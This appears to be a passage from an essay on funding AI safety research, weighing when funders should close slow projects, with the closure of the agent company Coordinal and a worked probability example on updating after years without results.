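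Coordinal, a small company that had built a system for running AI agents, showed in 2026 that even a hurried closure can leave a useful record. It decided to stop after a final push unless someone funded it, and Coefficient Giving declined its $1 million budget. Its founder published what had worked and what hadn't. The agents' average score on a set of AI research tasks had roughly tripled in a month, using about $30,000 of computing, but a friend who tried the company's app couldn't work out how to use it. Coordinal was doing quick work, and small organisations often close whatever their horizon. Showing that funders are abandoning slow research would require comparing how often slow and quick projects of the same size shut down.

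### Whether these rules protect failed research

Sceptics of slow research can point out that nearly all these rules delay closures, and that the people who argue for patience often have jobs that depend on it. If six out of ten slow teams are on the wrong track and the rules keep those six going for an extra two years, the cost is £14.4 million at £1.2 million per team per year. That money could have paid for quick work with a much better chance of being useful in time.

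Part of the answer is to apply the delays only to changes in forecasts. If a team's central idea fails a fair test, the funder should act at once, whether transformative AI seems two years away or forty. MIRI's leaders didn't need a new forecast to stop making their 2017 research their main effort after about three years, nor did DeepMind's team need one to move away from sparse autoencoders when the results disappointed them.

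That answer is weakest for projects with no clear test, which include much of agent foundations. If evidence never arrives, the team can say at every review that nothing has gone wrong. A reviewer should therefore count a long period without results as evidence against the project's central idea. Suppose a reviewer gave that idea a 40% chance of being correct and judged the project worth 4 times the quick alternative. Suppose also that a correct idea had a 50% chance of producing a striking result within five years, and a wrong one had a 10% chance. If five years pass without such a result, the chance that the idea is correct falls to 27%, and the project's value falls in proportion, to 2.7 times the quick alternative.

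If the team still says it needs ten more years, that value falls between the old break-even multiple of 2.1 and the new one of 3.0. Neither the disappointing research nor the shorter forecast would have justified closing the project on its own, but together they do. The reviewer should close it and publish both numbers, so that if forecasts lengthen again, another funder can see that the project might be worth reviving.
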